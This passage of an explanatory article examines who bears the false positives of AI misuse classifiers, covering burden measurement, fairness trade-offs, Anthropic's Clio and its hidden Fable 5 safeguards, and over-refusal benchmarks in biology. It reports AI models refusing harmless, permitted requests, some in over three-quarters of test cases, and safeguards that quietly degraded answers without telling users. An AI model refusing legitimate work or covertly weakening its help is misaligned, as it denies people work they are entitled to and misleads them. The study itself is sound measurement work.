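Misuse can also look ordinary. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* uses a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots as an example of something rare that has no clear distinguishing features. A poisoner who asks two short questions about a garden plant looks like a gardener. An anomaly detector could easily miss the poisoner and flag someone who has cataloged 300 toxic species.

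These errors can also carry over to later classifiers. Shekhar and colleagues warn that developers may use reviewed cases as training labels for a later system. Those cases come disproportionately from the groups that the first detector flagged, so the later system may flag the same groups even more.

### Blocking a whole subject

Policy detection rules can be too broad, even though they don't treat rarity as suspicious. Axelsson warns that making a pattern more general to catch more variations of an attack also raises the risk of false alarms. The broadest pattern covers an entire subject. A developer who can't reliably separate dual-use requests from harmless ones may block both, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin in biology. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still describes the blocks as "intentionally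 broad". They cover a large fraction of dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design.

Companies set very different thresholds for refusal. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) put legitimate biology questions to four models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 33.1% and 32.0% of them, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A strict model's refusals can still depend on more than the topic. In another of Mahato's tests, which matched dual-use and harmless prompts by topic, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 harmless ones.

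Narrowing a broad rule reduces the number of false flags but can concentrate them on fewer people. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules to allow more everyday health and educational questions. Fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests, but dual-use toxicology requests still went to the weaker model. Suppose the old rule had wrongly flagged 100,000 harmless conversations, including 5,000 from amateur toxicologists. If the new rule removes 85,000 of these flags but none of the toxicologists', the toxicologists' share of the false flags rises from 5% to 33%. They are flagged no more often than before, but most of the other users who used to complain no longer have a reason to.

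### More conversations, more false flags

A hobbyist who keeps returning to a subject has many chances to be falsely flagged. If each conversation has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 conversations is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At the same rate, someone who raises the subject only five times has about a 5% chance.

The errors probably aren't independent, because each hobbyist uses the same words again and again. Suppose a tenth of hobbyists use a term that triggers the classifier in 10% of their conversations, and the others never trigger it. The average false-flag rate is still 1% per conversation. But if each hobbyist has 200 conversations, about 10% of them get an average of 20 false flags each, and the rest get none.

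The difference matters if a company suspends accounts after a certain number of flags. These are the shares of harmless hobbyists who would lose their accounts within 200 conversations:

| Flags before suspension | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on a tenth of hobbyists |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 10% |

The company can protect nearly all harmless hobbyists by waiting for more flags before it closes an account, but only if the classifier's errors are independent. If the errors are concentrated on the same tenth of hobbyists, waiting barely helps, and those people still lose their accounts.

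Repeated flags can also seem like much stronger evidence than they are. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations, a flag multiplied the odds of misuse by 190, which raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1.9%. A company that treats a second flag as independent will multiply the odds by 190 again and conclude that the chance is 78%. If the same thing triggered both flags, the second adds no evidence and the chance is still about 2%, well below the roughly 9% needed to justify a ban given the harms assumed in that example.

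Some false alarms recur because the classifier reads more than the current conversation. Anthropic's checks also cover the assistant's memory, so a saved note about venom might raise the score of conversations unrelated to snakes.

### The case for using topic anyway

A classifier that ignored topic would miss a lot of misuse. In the plant poison example, flagging every conversation on the topic catches 500 of the 1,000 cases, while flagging the same number at random would catch one. Developers can look for other clues, but if they give up topic, which multiplies the odds of misuse by 500 in this example, they will have to either miss more misuse or flag more people elsewhere.

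Even a 1 in 2,000 chance of misuse justifies a flag if a miss is at least about 2,000 times as bad as a false flag. That is easy to believe when the misuse is a biological weapon and the false flag means an answer from a weaker model. HaloGuard's developers set out to reduce false positives, yet they allow only a narrow range of harmless requests close to chemical and biological weapons, and a much broader range close to drugs and fraud.

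An exemption for people who say they're hobbyists probably wouldn't work for long. A stated hobby is evidence against misuse only if misusers claim one less often than harmless users do, and the exemption would give misusers a reason to claim one. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several state actors likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Someone in such a program could presumably pose convincingly as a snake keeper.

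Rarity alone is harder to defend as evidence of misuse. Shekhar and colleagues call it unjust to flag a small group more often when membership is unrelated to the behavior the detector is meant to find. That objection applies fully to people who collect antique typewriters, but less to people interested in snake venom if venom does come up more often in misuse.

### Evidence beyond the topic

A person's intended use of a dangerous substance is often more informative than the substance itself. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes a system that assesses the chemical compound and the requested action separately, and combines the assessments only when deciding whether to proceed. In tests, the system blocked or held for review every operational request in the risk group, while allowing most requests for descriptions or protective advice. That distinction would help the novelist, who wants to know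 what a country doctor would have noticed, but it might not help an amateur toxicologist, because serious hobbyists ask specific questions about doses and extraction.

A sequence of requests can reveal a plan that no single message shows, but classifiers can learn shortcuts from sequences too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read records of the tools an AI agent has used, such as email or payment services. With an attack rate of 2%, one detector had a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the proportion of harmless records that looked like attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

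Once more than about half of the tool calls involved tools missing from the training data, detectors that had outperformed others on familiar tools did worse than them. Text classifiers have a similar problem with unfamiliar hobbies. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal in ranking, so developers may be able to prevent some of these errors.

Account history can help as well. If a long record of ordinary conversations about snakes is ten times as common among harmless users as among misusers, having one lowers a user's chance of misuse from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But someone who took up the hobby last week has no such record, and earlier false flags could count against a hobbyist who does. Companies can also check credentials. Anthropic runs verification programs for life science professionals and people doing defensive cybersecurity work, but an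 amateur with no employer or laboratory may find it hard to qualify.

To use sequences and account history, a company must keep and examine more of what people write. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that everyone who uses Fable 5 must accept that Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. A record long enough to show that a snake keeper's questions are harmless would probably also include questions about illness, debts and family. The company would have to keep such records for everyone, since it can't know in advance whose hobby will trigger the classifier. Some hobbyists might reasonably prefer the occasional false flag, especially if it only means getting an answer from a weaker model.

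## How to measure who bears the false positives

Hobbyists can't judge whether that bargain is worth it unless they know how often the classifier flags people like them, and the overall false-positive rate doesn't reveal this. Suppose an assistant handles 1 million harmless conversations in a month and its classifier wrongly flags 500 of them, a rate of 0.05%. Of the million, 1,000 are about keeping venomous snakes, and the classifier flags 25% of those. Snake keepers then get 250 of the 500 false flags, so 0.1% of harmless use carries half of the burden. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

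| | Snake keepers | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| False flags | 250 | 250 |
| Group false-positive rate | 25% | 0.025% |
| Share of harmless use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Burden share | 50% | 50% |
| People | 50 | 50,000 |
| False flags per person | 5 | 0.005 |

The *group false-positive rate* is the share of a group's harmless conversations that the classifier flags. The *burden share* is the fraction of all false positives that falls on the group, and it is useful mainly when compared with the group's share of harmless use. The snake keepers' burden share is 500 times their share of harmless use, which means their false-positive rate is 500 times the overall average. Their rate is about 1,000 times everyone else's. The second ratio is higher because the overall average includes the snake keepers, who account for half of the false positives.

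If the company lowered the snake keepers' rate to match everyone else's, the overall rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.025%. Removing the 250 false flags on everyone else would lower the overall rate by the same amount and spare about 1 user in 200 a single flag. A developer who tracks only the overall rate has no reason to prefer the first fix.

Flags per person depend on how often people return to the subject. The 50 snake keepers in the table each have 20 conversations and get five false flags on average. If 1,000 people had one conversation each instead, the group's rate and burden share would be the same, but nobody would get more than one flag.

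Some flags also do more harm than others. An earlier example counted an answer from a weaker model as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful ban as 1,000. If five of the snake keepers' flags lead to bans and the other 495 flags in the table lead only to the weaker model, snake keepers bear 95% of the harm (5,245 of 5,495 units). The weights are a matter of judgment, so a company that reports a weighted figure should also report how many flags had each consequence.

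### Drawing a concentration curve

The measurements so far require someone to have thought of checking snake keepers. A concentration curve shows how unevenly the errors fall across all topics at once. The company sorts topics from the highest false-positive rate to the lowest, then plots the cumulative share of false flags against the cumulative share of harmless use. If every topic has the same false-positive rate, the curve is a straight diagonal line. In the example, it rises to 50% of false flags at 0.1% of harmless use, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner.

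Economists draw a similar curve for incomes and summarize it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.5 both for the snake example and for a classifier that spreads all its false flags evenly over half of traffic, though the second problem is much milder. The curve, especially its first fraction of a percent, is therefore more informative than the coefficient.

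A curve of false flags per person is easy to misread. If 500 false flags fall at random on 50,050 users, about 1% of users get all of them because there are so few flags. The number of people with repeated flags is a better warning sign. By chance, only two or three users would get more than one flag in the month. In the snake example, about 49 of the 50 snake keepers would get more than one, even if the classifier's errors on their conversations were independent. Counting repeats doesn't require a list of topics, but persistent misusers also collect repeated flags, so someone still has to look at the conversations.

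### Why the rates can't all be equal

A company that finds such a gap might want every group to have the same false-positive rate. It might also want equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group, but it generally can't achieve both.

Suppose 10,000 conversations are about toxicology and 1 million are about other topics, and each set contains 100 cases of misuse. The base rate is 1% in toxicology and 0.01% elsewhere. The classifier catches 90% of misuse in both.

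| | Toxicology | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| **With equal precision** | | |
| False flags | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.91% | 0.009% |
| **With equal false-positive rates** | | |
| False flags | 10 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the classifier has equal precision on toxicology conversations and all others, a harmless toxicology conversation is about 100 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless conversation about something else. If the false-positive rates are equal instead, flags are usually right on toxicology conversations but usually wrong on others.

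The conflict follows from the definitions. Precision fixes the number of false flags for each correct one, and recall and the base rate fix the number of correct ones. Dividing the false flags by the number of harmless conversations gives:

false-positive rate = recall × (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

When two groups have different base rates, they can have equal precision and recall only if their false-positive rates differ, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes. Equalizing precision and the false-positive rate instead requires unequal recall. In the example, the company would have to catch about 100 times as large a share of misuse elsewhere as in toxicology, for instance 90% against 0.9%.

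Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the result while studying COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An earlier version of the paper (2016) gives reoffending rates in the data of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for the two groups at most cutoffs for "high risk", but its error rates were unequal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related result in 2016. *The Impossibility of "Fairness"* (2017) generalizes both results and allows exceptions only for predictors that are infallible or trivial.

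These results don't determine which measure to give up, because that depends on the complaint. A harmless toxicologist who objects to being flagged more often than a harmless gardener is complaining about false-positive rates. Someone whom a reviewer already suspects because of a flag cares more about precision, since it determines how much suspicion the flag deserves. A club of snake keepers who say they are inconvenienced for everyone else's safety can point to their burden share, and a member who gets a fallback every week can point to flags per person. People who might be poisoned care about recall.

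Which error rates should be equal also depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, while equal false-positive rates matter more for detention, where an error means locking up someone who wouldn't have offended. By that reasoning, equal false-positive rates matter more for account bans than for a first-stage classifier whose flags go to a second check.

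Equalizing false-positive rates can also burden one group without helping the other. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a shared threshold gives false-positive rates of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in another. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its rate to 26.9%. This closes the gap by flagging many more harmless people in the second group, with no benefit to the first. The lower threshold also catches more true cases in the second group, cutting its miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, but by the formula above, precision for that group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

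*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that a group's false-positive rate is a poor guide to how well the group is doing, because the rate depends on who else is in it. If the company counts 4,000 routine questions about corn snakes as part of the venomous snake topic, and the classifier flags almost none of them, the group's rate falls from 25% to about 5%, even though the 50 venomous snake keepers still get 250 false flags.

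The strongest defense of unequal false positive rates is the earlier rule of flagging any conversation whose chance of misuse is high enough, whatever the topic. If misuse is 100 times as common in toxicology, more harmless toxicology conversations will cross that line. But this defense works only if the scores are accurate for toxicology. A score is *calibrated* if it matches real frequencies, so that about 2% of the conversations with a score of 2% are misuse. If 2% of all conversations with that score are misuse, but only 0.02% of the toxicology ones are, the score exaggerates the risk of toxicology, and the danger doesn't justify the higher rate.

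*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also points out that a calibrated score can still be unfair. A classifier that gives every toxicology question the same 1% score could be right on average while ignoring evidence that would easily separate a novelist from a poisoner.

### Measuring a group too small to sample

Checking all 1 million conversations would reveal the snake keepers' 25% rate, but companies usually review samples. A random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten conversations about venomous snakes. On average, the classifier wrongly flags two or three of those ten, and there is a 6% chance that it flags none.

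Finding no errors in a small sample therefore proves little. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 3/*n*. Zero errors in 300 conversations are therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%. With only ten conversations, the exact limit is 26%, so finding no errors wouldn't rule out the rate in the example. Showing that the snake keepers' rate is no higher than the overall 0.05% would take about 6,000 conversations without an error, six times as many as they have in a month. Conversations from the same person also tend to repeat the same words, so 300 conversations from 15 people provide less information than 300 from 300 people.

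The company can instead oversample small groups. With 300 snake conversations, it would expect about 75 false flags and could place the rate between roughly 20% and 30%. When it calculates the overall rate, it then has to weight each group by its share of all conversations. Without weighting, a sample of 300 snake conversations and 9,700 others would contain about 77 false flags, a rate of 0.77%, which is 15 times the true figure.

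It is often cheaper to start with the flags. A random sample of 100 false flags would include about 50 on snake conversations, which gives the burden share directly. The company then needs only the topic's share of all harmless traffic:

group false-positive rate = overall false-positive rate × burden share / share of harmless use

That gives 0.05% × 50% / 0.1% = 25%. Software can count topics, so nobody has to judge the intent behind a million conversations, but someone still has to decide which of the sampled flags are false.

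### Searching for groups nobody thought of

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a group with a high false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless conversations about mushrooms in English and about snakes in Spanish, but none about mushrooms in Spanish or snakes in English. If the four sets are the same size, the false-positive rate is 1% for mushrooms, snakes, English and Spanish alike, so a company that checks topics and languages separately will see no difference between groups.

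Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. Their method looks for unfair false positives by keeping only the harmless items and searching for a rule that picks out a group with an unusual flag rate. They prove that this search is as hard as finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, a standard problem in machine learning. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as workable with ordinary machine-learning methods. The same review describes a training procedure in which one algorithm improves the classifier while another looks for the group the classifier treats worst. It also cites experiments in which common fairness methods met the requirements for each broad group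 but often violated them substantially for combinations of groups.

Kearns and colleagues' definition has a drawback for rare hobbies because it multiplies the gap in flag rates by the size of the group. For the snake keepers, a gap of about 25 percentage points times 0.1% gives 0.025 points. An auditor who tolerates anything below 0.1 points would pass the classifier. Weighting by size makes the search statistically manageable, since very small groups are hard to measure. But a company that cares about niche interests has to set a very low tolerance or also look at the unweighted gap.

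*Multicalibration*, a related standard, requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Testing for it would reveal whether a classifier exaggerates the danger of snake questions, if snake questions are one of the groups and the company has enough of them with known outcomes. It wouldn't equalize false-positive rates, because a group with a higher base rate would still tend to have a larger share of its harmless conversations above the threshold.

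A search across many groups will also find some with high false positive rates by chance. If the million harmless conversations were divided into 1,000 topics of equal size and the 500 false flags fell at random, the average topic would get half a flag. About 14 topics would still get three or more, at least six times the average, and a report could give a convincing but false explanation for why the classifier flags them so often. Chance can't plausibly explain a topic with 250 flags. For smaller excesses, the company can use one month's conversations to find suspicious groups and the next month's to check them.

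### When nobody knows which flags are wrong

The examples so far assume that someone knows which conversations are harmless, but in practice reviewers see mostly flagged ones. They can estimate precision from these, but they can't calculate recall because they don't know how much misuse the classifier missed. The false-positive rate is a little easier to estimate. Misuse is rare enough that the total number of conversations is a good substitute for the number of harmless ones, though the number of false flags is still uncertain.

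Reviewers often can't tell whether a flagged conversation is misuse. Suppose they review 300 flagged conversations about venom and judge 200 harmless and 10 misuse, but can't decide on the other 90. Precision could be anywhere from 3% to 33%. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the 90, which would give 5%, or counting them all as misuse as a precaution. The unclear cases probably include many serious hobbyists.

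The number of false positives also depends on whether deliberate blocks count as errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that its cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But that count excludes deliberate blocks, and the card also announces a wider safety margin. False positives can therefore fall while harmless users are blocked just as often. Measuring the burden on users requires a second count that includes deliberate blocks.

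Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would help estimate recall, much as some benefit agencies audit claims at random. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find one case, and would read the private conversations of thousands of people nobody suspects.

Appeals take less effort to gather, and content platforms collect many of them. But they come only from people who notice a flag and bother to complain, so they miss anyone who has given up on the assistant. Suppose the snake keepers have grown used to fallbacks and appeal 4% of their 250 false flags, while everyone else appeals 20% of theirs. Snake keepers then file 10 of the 60 appeals, or 17%, although they receive half of the false flags.

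### Grouping conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant without having staff read the conversations. A language model first summarizes each conversation, for example by stating its topic. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the ones that are close together. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system assigned 94% to the right high-level category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

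Clustering conversations supplies the topics that a concentration curve needs. Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. A cluster with many flags and a low rating was a possible source of false positives, and one with few flags and a high rating might contain misuse that the classifiers had missed.

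The false positives included requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security or networking, and conversations about the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. Few developers would probably have thought to test for the last of these. The comparison also found false negatives. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

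Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the correct answers for this comparison. They found the ratings highly reliable, but the method can only find errors that the model and the classifiers don't share. If both wrongly treat snake venom as a harmful topic, that cluster will have a high rating and a high flag rate, and the flags will look correct.

Clustering may also hide small groups inside larger ones. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 from the snake keepers, 25 of them falsely flagged. If Clio puts those 100 in a cluster of 2,000 conversations about reptiles, the cluster's flag rate is about 1.3%, which is high but far below the snake keepers' 25%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering can work poorly for rare, outlying topics and that broad labels can hide important subtopics. In general research on usage, Clio also discards clusters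 with too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. Anthropic doesn't apply that rule when it uses Clio for safety, and it can link those results to individual accounts, so measuring small groups well means they lose some privacy.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends, and they describe its results as leads that need further checking. Anthropic doesn't take automated enforcement action based on clusters alone. Banning everyone in a suspicious cluster would also ban harmless people who happened to discuss the same thing. Staff used clusters to find networks of accounts generating spam, but they investigated the accounts before removing them.

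### A published figure for concentration

Companies rarely publish how their flags are distributed. Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with safeguards against using the model for frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train the largest language models. In the original system card, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

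This is a rough estimate of the share of organizations that would bear most of the interventions. It doesn't measure how often each would encounter one, which depends on how much they use the model. If the affected organizations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards would touch up to 30% of their requests, but if they were heavy users who produced 3% of traffic, the safeguards would touch at most 1%.

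The estimate also counts every intervention, mistaken or not. A safeguard aimed at a handful of AI developers should mostly affect a handful of organizations, so concentration alone isn't evidence of unfairness. Measuring who bore the errors would require knowing how many of the affected requests came from people doing something else, such as academic research or ordinary product development. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that few users would be affected but objected that they included people outside the leading companies who do work he considers crucial to AI safety.

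At first, users couldn't tell when these safeguards had intervened. When its biology and cybersecurity classifiers were triggered, Anthropic told users that a weaker model had taken over. With these safeguards, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) described a small travel app for which he had trained his own AI model to rank results. If Fable gave him bad advice on it, he couldn't know whether Fable had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had been triggered.

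Developers in that position can't report a false positive, so complaint data would have missed most of the errors. It could also have included mistaken reports from users who blamed the safeguards for ordinary bad answers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, many people on Twitter were confident that the real rate was far above 0.03%, though they had no way to measure it.

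Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic launched the model on a Tuesday and gave in to the protests late on Wednesday evening. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and users could report mistakes through feedback buttons or an appeal form. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the new arrangement shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but the passage on these safeguards no longer gives the 0.03% estimate.

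In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. It said a visible classifier has to be broader to resist this probing, while a hidden one can be narrow and make very few mistakes. Anthropic apologized for making the wrong tradeoff and warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false positives for a while. Mowshowitz still supported the change, arguing that a visible fallback in ten times as many cases would disrupt people less than the suspicion that any odd answer might be sabotage.

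The change also makes it hard to compare complaints from before and after. A rise could mean that the broader classifier made more mistakes, or that users could now see them.

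## Tests with harmless content on risky-looking topics

In a controlled test, researchers collect content that they have good reason to think is harmless, run a classifier on it and count the flags. The count doesn't depend on who notices a flag or complains about it. One of the best-known tests used comments about chess.

### The chess channel

On June 28, 2020, Antonio Radić, who hosts a popular chess channel on YouTube, was live-streaming a conversation with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura when the broadcast stopped. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content in its notice. According to Wired's *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (2021), YouTube took down one video for 24 hours, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) write in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* that it blocked the channel and restored it within a day. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white"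 had caused the ban, given the political situation at the time. YouTube called the removal a mistake but never gave a specific reason.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh set out to see whether chess talk could trip a hate-speech classifier. They gathered 681,995 comments by 172,034 users on 8,818 videos from five chess channels, including Radić's, and ran two classifiers on them. One had learned from Twitter posts and the other from posts on a white supremacist forum. The researchers then sampled 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. They judged that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and 5.7% were unclear. They also checked 100 flags from each classifier separately:

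| | Twitter classifier | Forum classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Flags that were hate speech | 5% | 15% |
| Flags that were not | 87% | 82% |
| Unclear | 8% | 3% |

If these shares hold for all the flags, each classifier correctly flagged roughly 430 comments. The Twitter classifier also flagged about 7,400 harmless ones and the forum classifier about 2,400. These rough estimates come from small samples, but they suggest false-positive rates of only about 1.1% and 0.35%. Most flags were wrong mainly because chess fans rarely post hate speech.

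The same would be true of any friendly YouTube comments. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh didn't run the classifiers on comments about other topics, such as cooking, so the study doesn't show whether chess comments are flagged more often than others. The flagged comments do suggest that chess vocabulary contributes. Many describe one color attacking or threatening the other, and the researchers thought words like "black", "white" and "attack" might be triggers.

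Wired tried some of the comments on classifiers from Facebook and from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. A dry remark about moving a king was rated 90% likely not to be hate speech. Another comment, which called White's attack "brutal" and had White "stomping all over" Black's defenses, was rated more than 60% likely to be hate speech. Both comments mention white, black and an attack, so those words alone weren't enough to produce a high hate-speech score.

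None of this establishes what happened to Radić, because the researchers didn't have YouTube's system, which was probably more sophisticated than theirs, and a hate-speech classifier is only one possible cause. KhudaBukhsh told Wired that nobody knows how often such mistakes happen, because the public doesn't hear about them when the YouTuber isn't famous.

### How over-refusal tests are built

The chess comments came from real users, but researchers testing AI assistants more often write the prompts themselves. They look for *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request. They usually put an alarming word into an innocent question, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

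*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first test built specifically for over-refusal. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts, in ten categories, showed that models refuse clearly safe requests worded like unsafe ones. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that blocked toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

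NotInject applies the idea to prompt injection detectors. To build it, *InjecGuard* (2024) compared known attacks with ordinary user messages and picked out words that were much more common in the attacks. It discarded words that didn't really suggest an attack, then had a language model write harmless sentences with the remaining ones. NotInject has three sets of 113 sentences, with one trigger word per sentence in the first set, two in the second and three in the third.

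The sets differ in how many trigger words each sentence contains, so they can show how a classifier responds as those words accumulate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a safety classifier called Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and four of those with three. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing in any set.

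A classifier can get a perfect score on harmless prompts by flagging almost nothing, so researchers often add harmful prompts, ideally matched to the harmless ones in topic and wording. If a classifier flags both prompts in a pair, it is probably reacting to something they share. If it flags only the harmful one, it has picked up at least some of the difference. Conversely, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can look strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

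These tests can reveal which cues trigger errors, but they don't measure the error rate users experience, because testers choose the prompts to be difficult. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 30% of hard negatives (harmless items chosen because they look like misuse) and 0.1% of other harmless messages. Its test error rate is 30% regardless of how common such items are in real use, but its overall false-positive rate is about 0.4% if 1% of real harmless messages resemble the hard negatives, and about 0.1% if only 0.01% do.

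Rankings can also depend on which prompts are used. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models on a fixed set of harmless prompts and on a newly generated set. GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth on the new prompts, and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. Claude 3.5 came last on both sets, wrongly refusing about 32% of the prompts in each.

### Biology and chemistry

Newer tests concentrate on fields where wrongly refusing or wrongly helping could cause harm. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within a set, only the target changes. One set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a staphylococcus toxin that US law strictly controls. The three groups of prompts are similar in length, so a model can't tell them apart by length.

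Thirteen of the 19 models tested in May 2026 refused between 0% and 6% of the prompts about human proteins, but Kimi K2.6 refused the most, at 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Some of the low rates came from models that refuse almost nothing. On 15 separate requests that any careful model should decline, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts.

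The human proteins carried no biosecurity warnings, so something else must have caused the refusals. For the four Claude models, the cause seems to have been the type of task. They refused 10% of these prompts when the task was predicting a protein's structure and 84% when it was designing an enzyme, though each type had only a handful of prompts. Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the human protein prompts, and the next version, Opus 4.7, refused more than twice as many. Both versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's added strictness could not improve results there.

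Weidener and colleagues rank models by the percentage of dangerous targets they refuse minus the percentage of human proteins they refuse. Grok 4.20 came first because it refused 81.7% of the dangerous targets and 3.0% of the human proteins. But the prompts about dangerous targets also describe legitimate research, such as developing a drug against a toxin. Many of those refusals are therefore also false positives under the harm-based definition, yet they raise a model's rank.

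*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 fictional tasks whose wording doesn't reveal the hazard. One routine task, similar to the work of antivenom researchers, asks for small proteins that bind to a toxin in cobra venom. A dangerous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file reveals that it is a toxin.

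The researchers ran ten models in 16 configurations, which refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that wording triggered both. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could inspect the files. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%.

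The design makes a filter based only on wording look especially bad, because the routine tasks are full of alarming terms and the dangerous ones avoid them. Real misusers may not avoid such terms so carefully. Still, a filter that blocks the antivenom researcher and allows the toxin request produces both a false positive and a false negative.

A third test had much more favorable results. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the prompts they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the smallest share of these, 76.3%, but it also refused the largest share of the prompts it should refuse, 96.4%. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of them.

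Claude wrongly refused general questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology, biosafety or bioweapons, far more often than questions from other parts of biology. An average over all 144 prompts therefore understates how often it wrongly refuses someone whose hobby is the history of biological weapons.

The same models can look very different on the two sets of harmless prompts:

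| Model | Refused in *RefusalBench* (human proteins) | Refused in *BioTIER* (harmless biology) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% |

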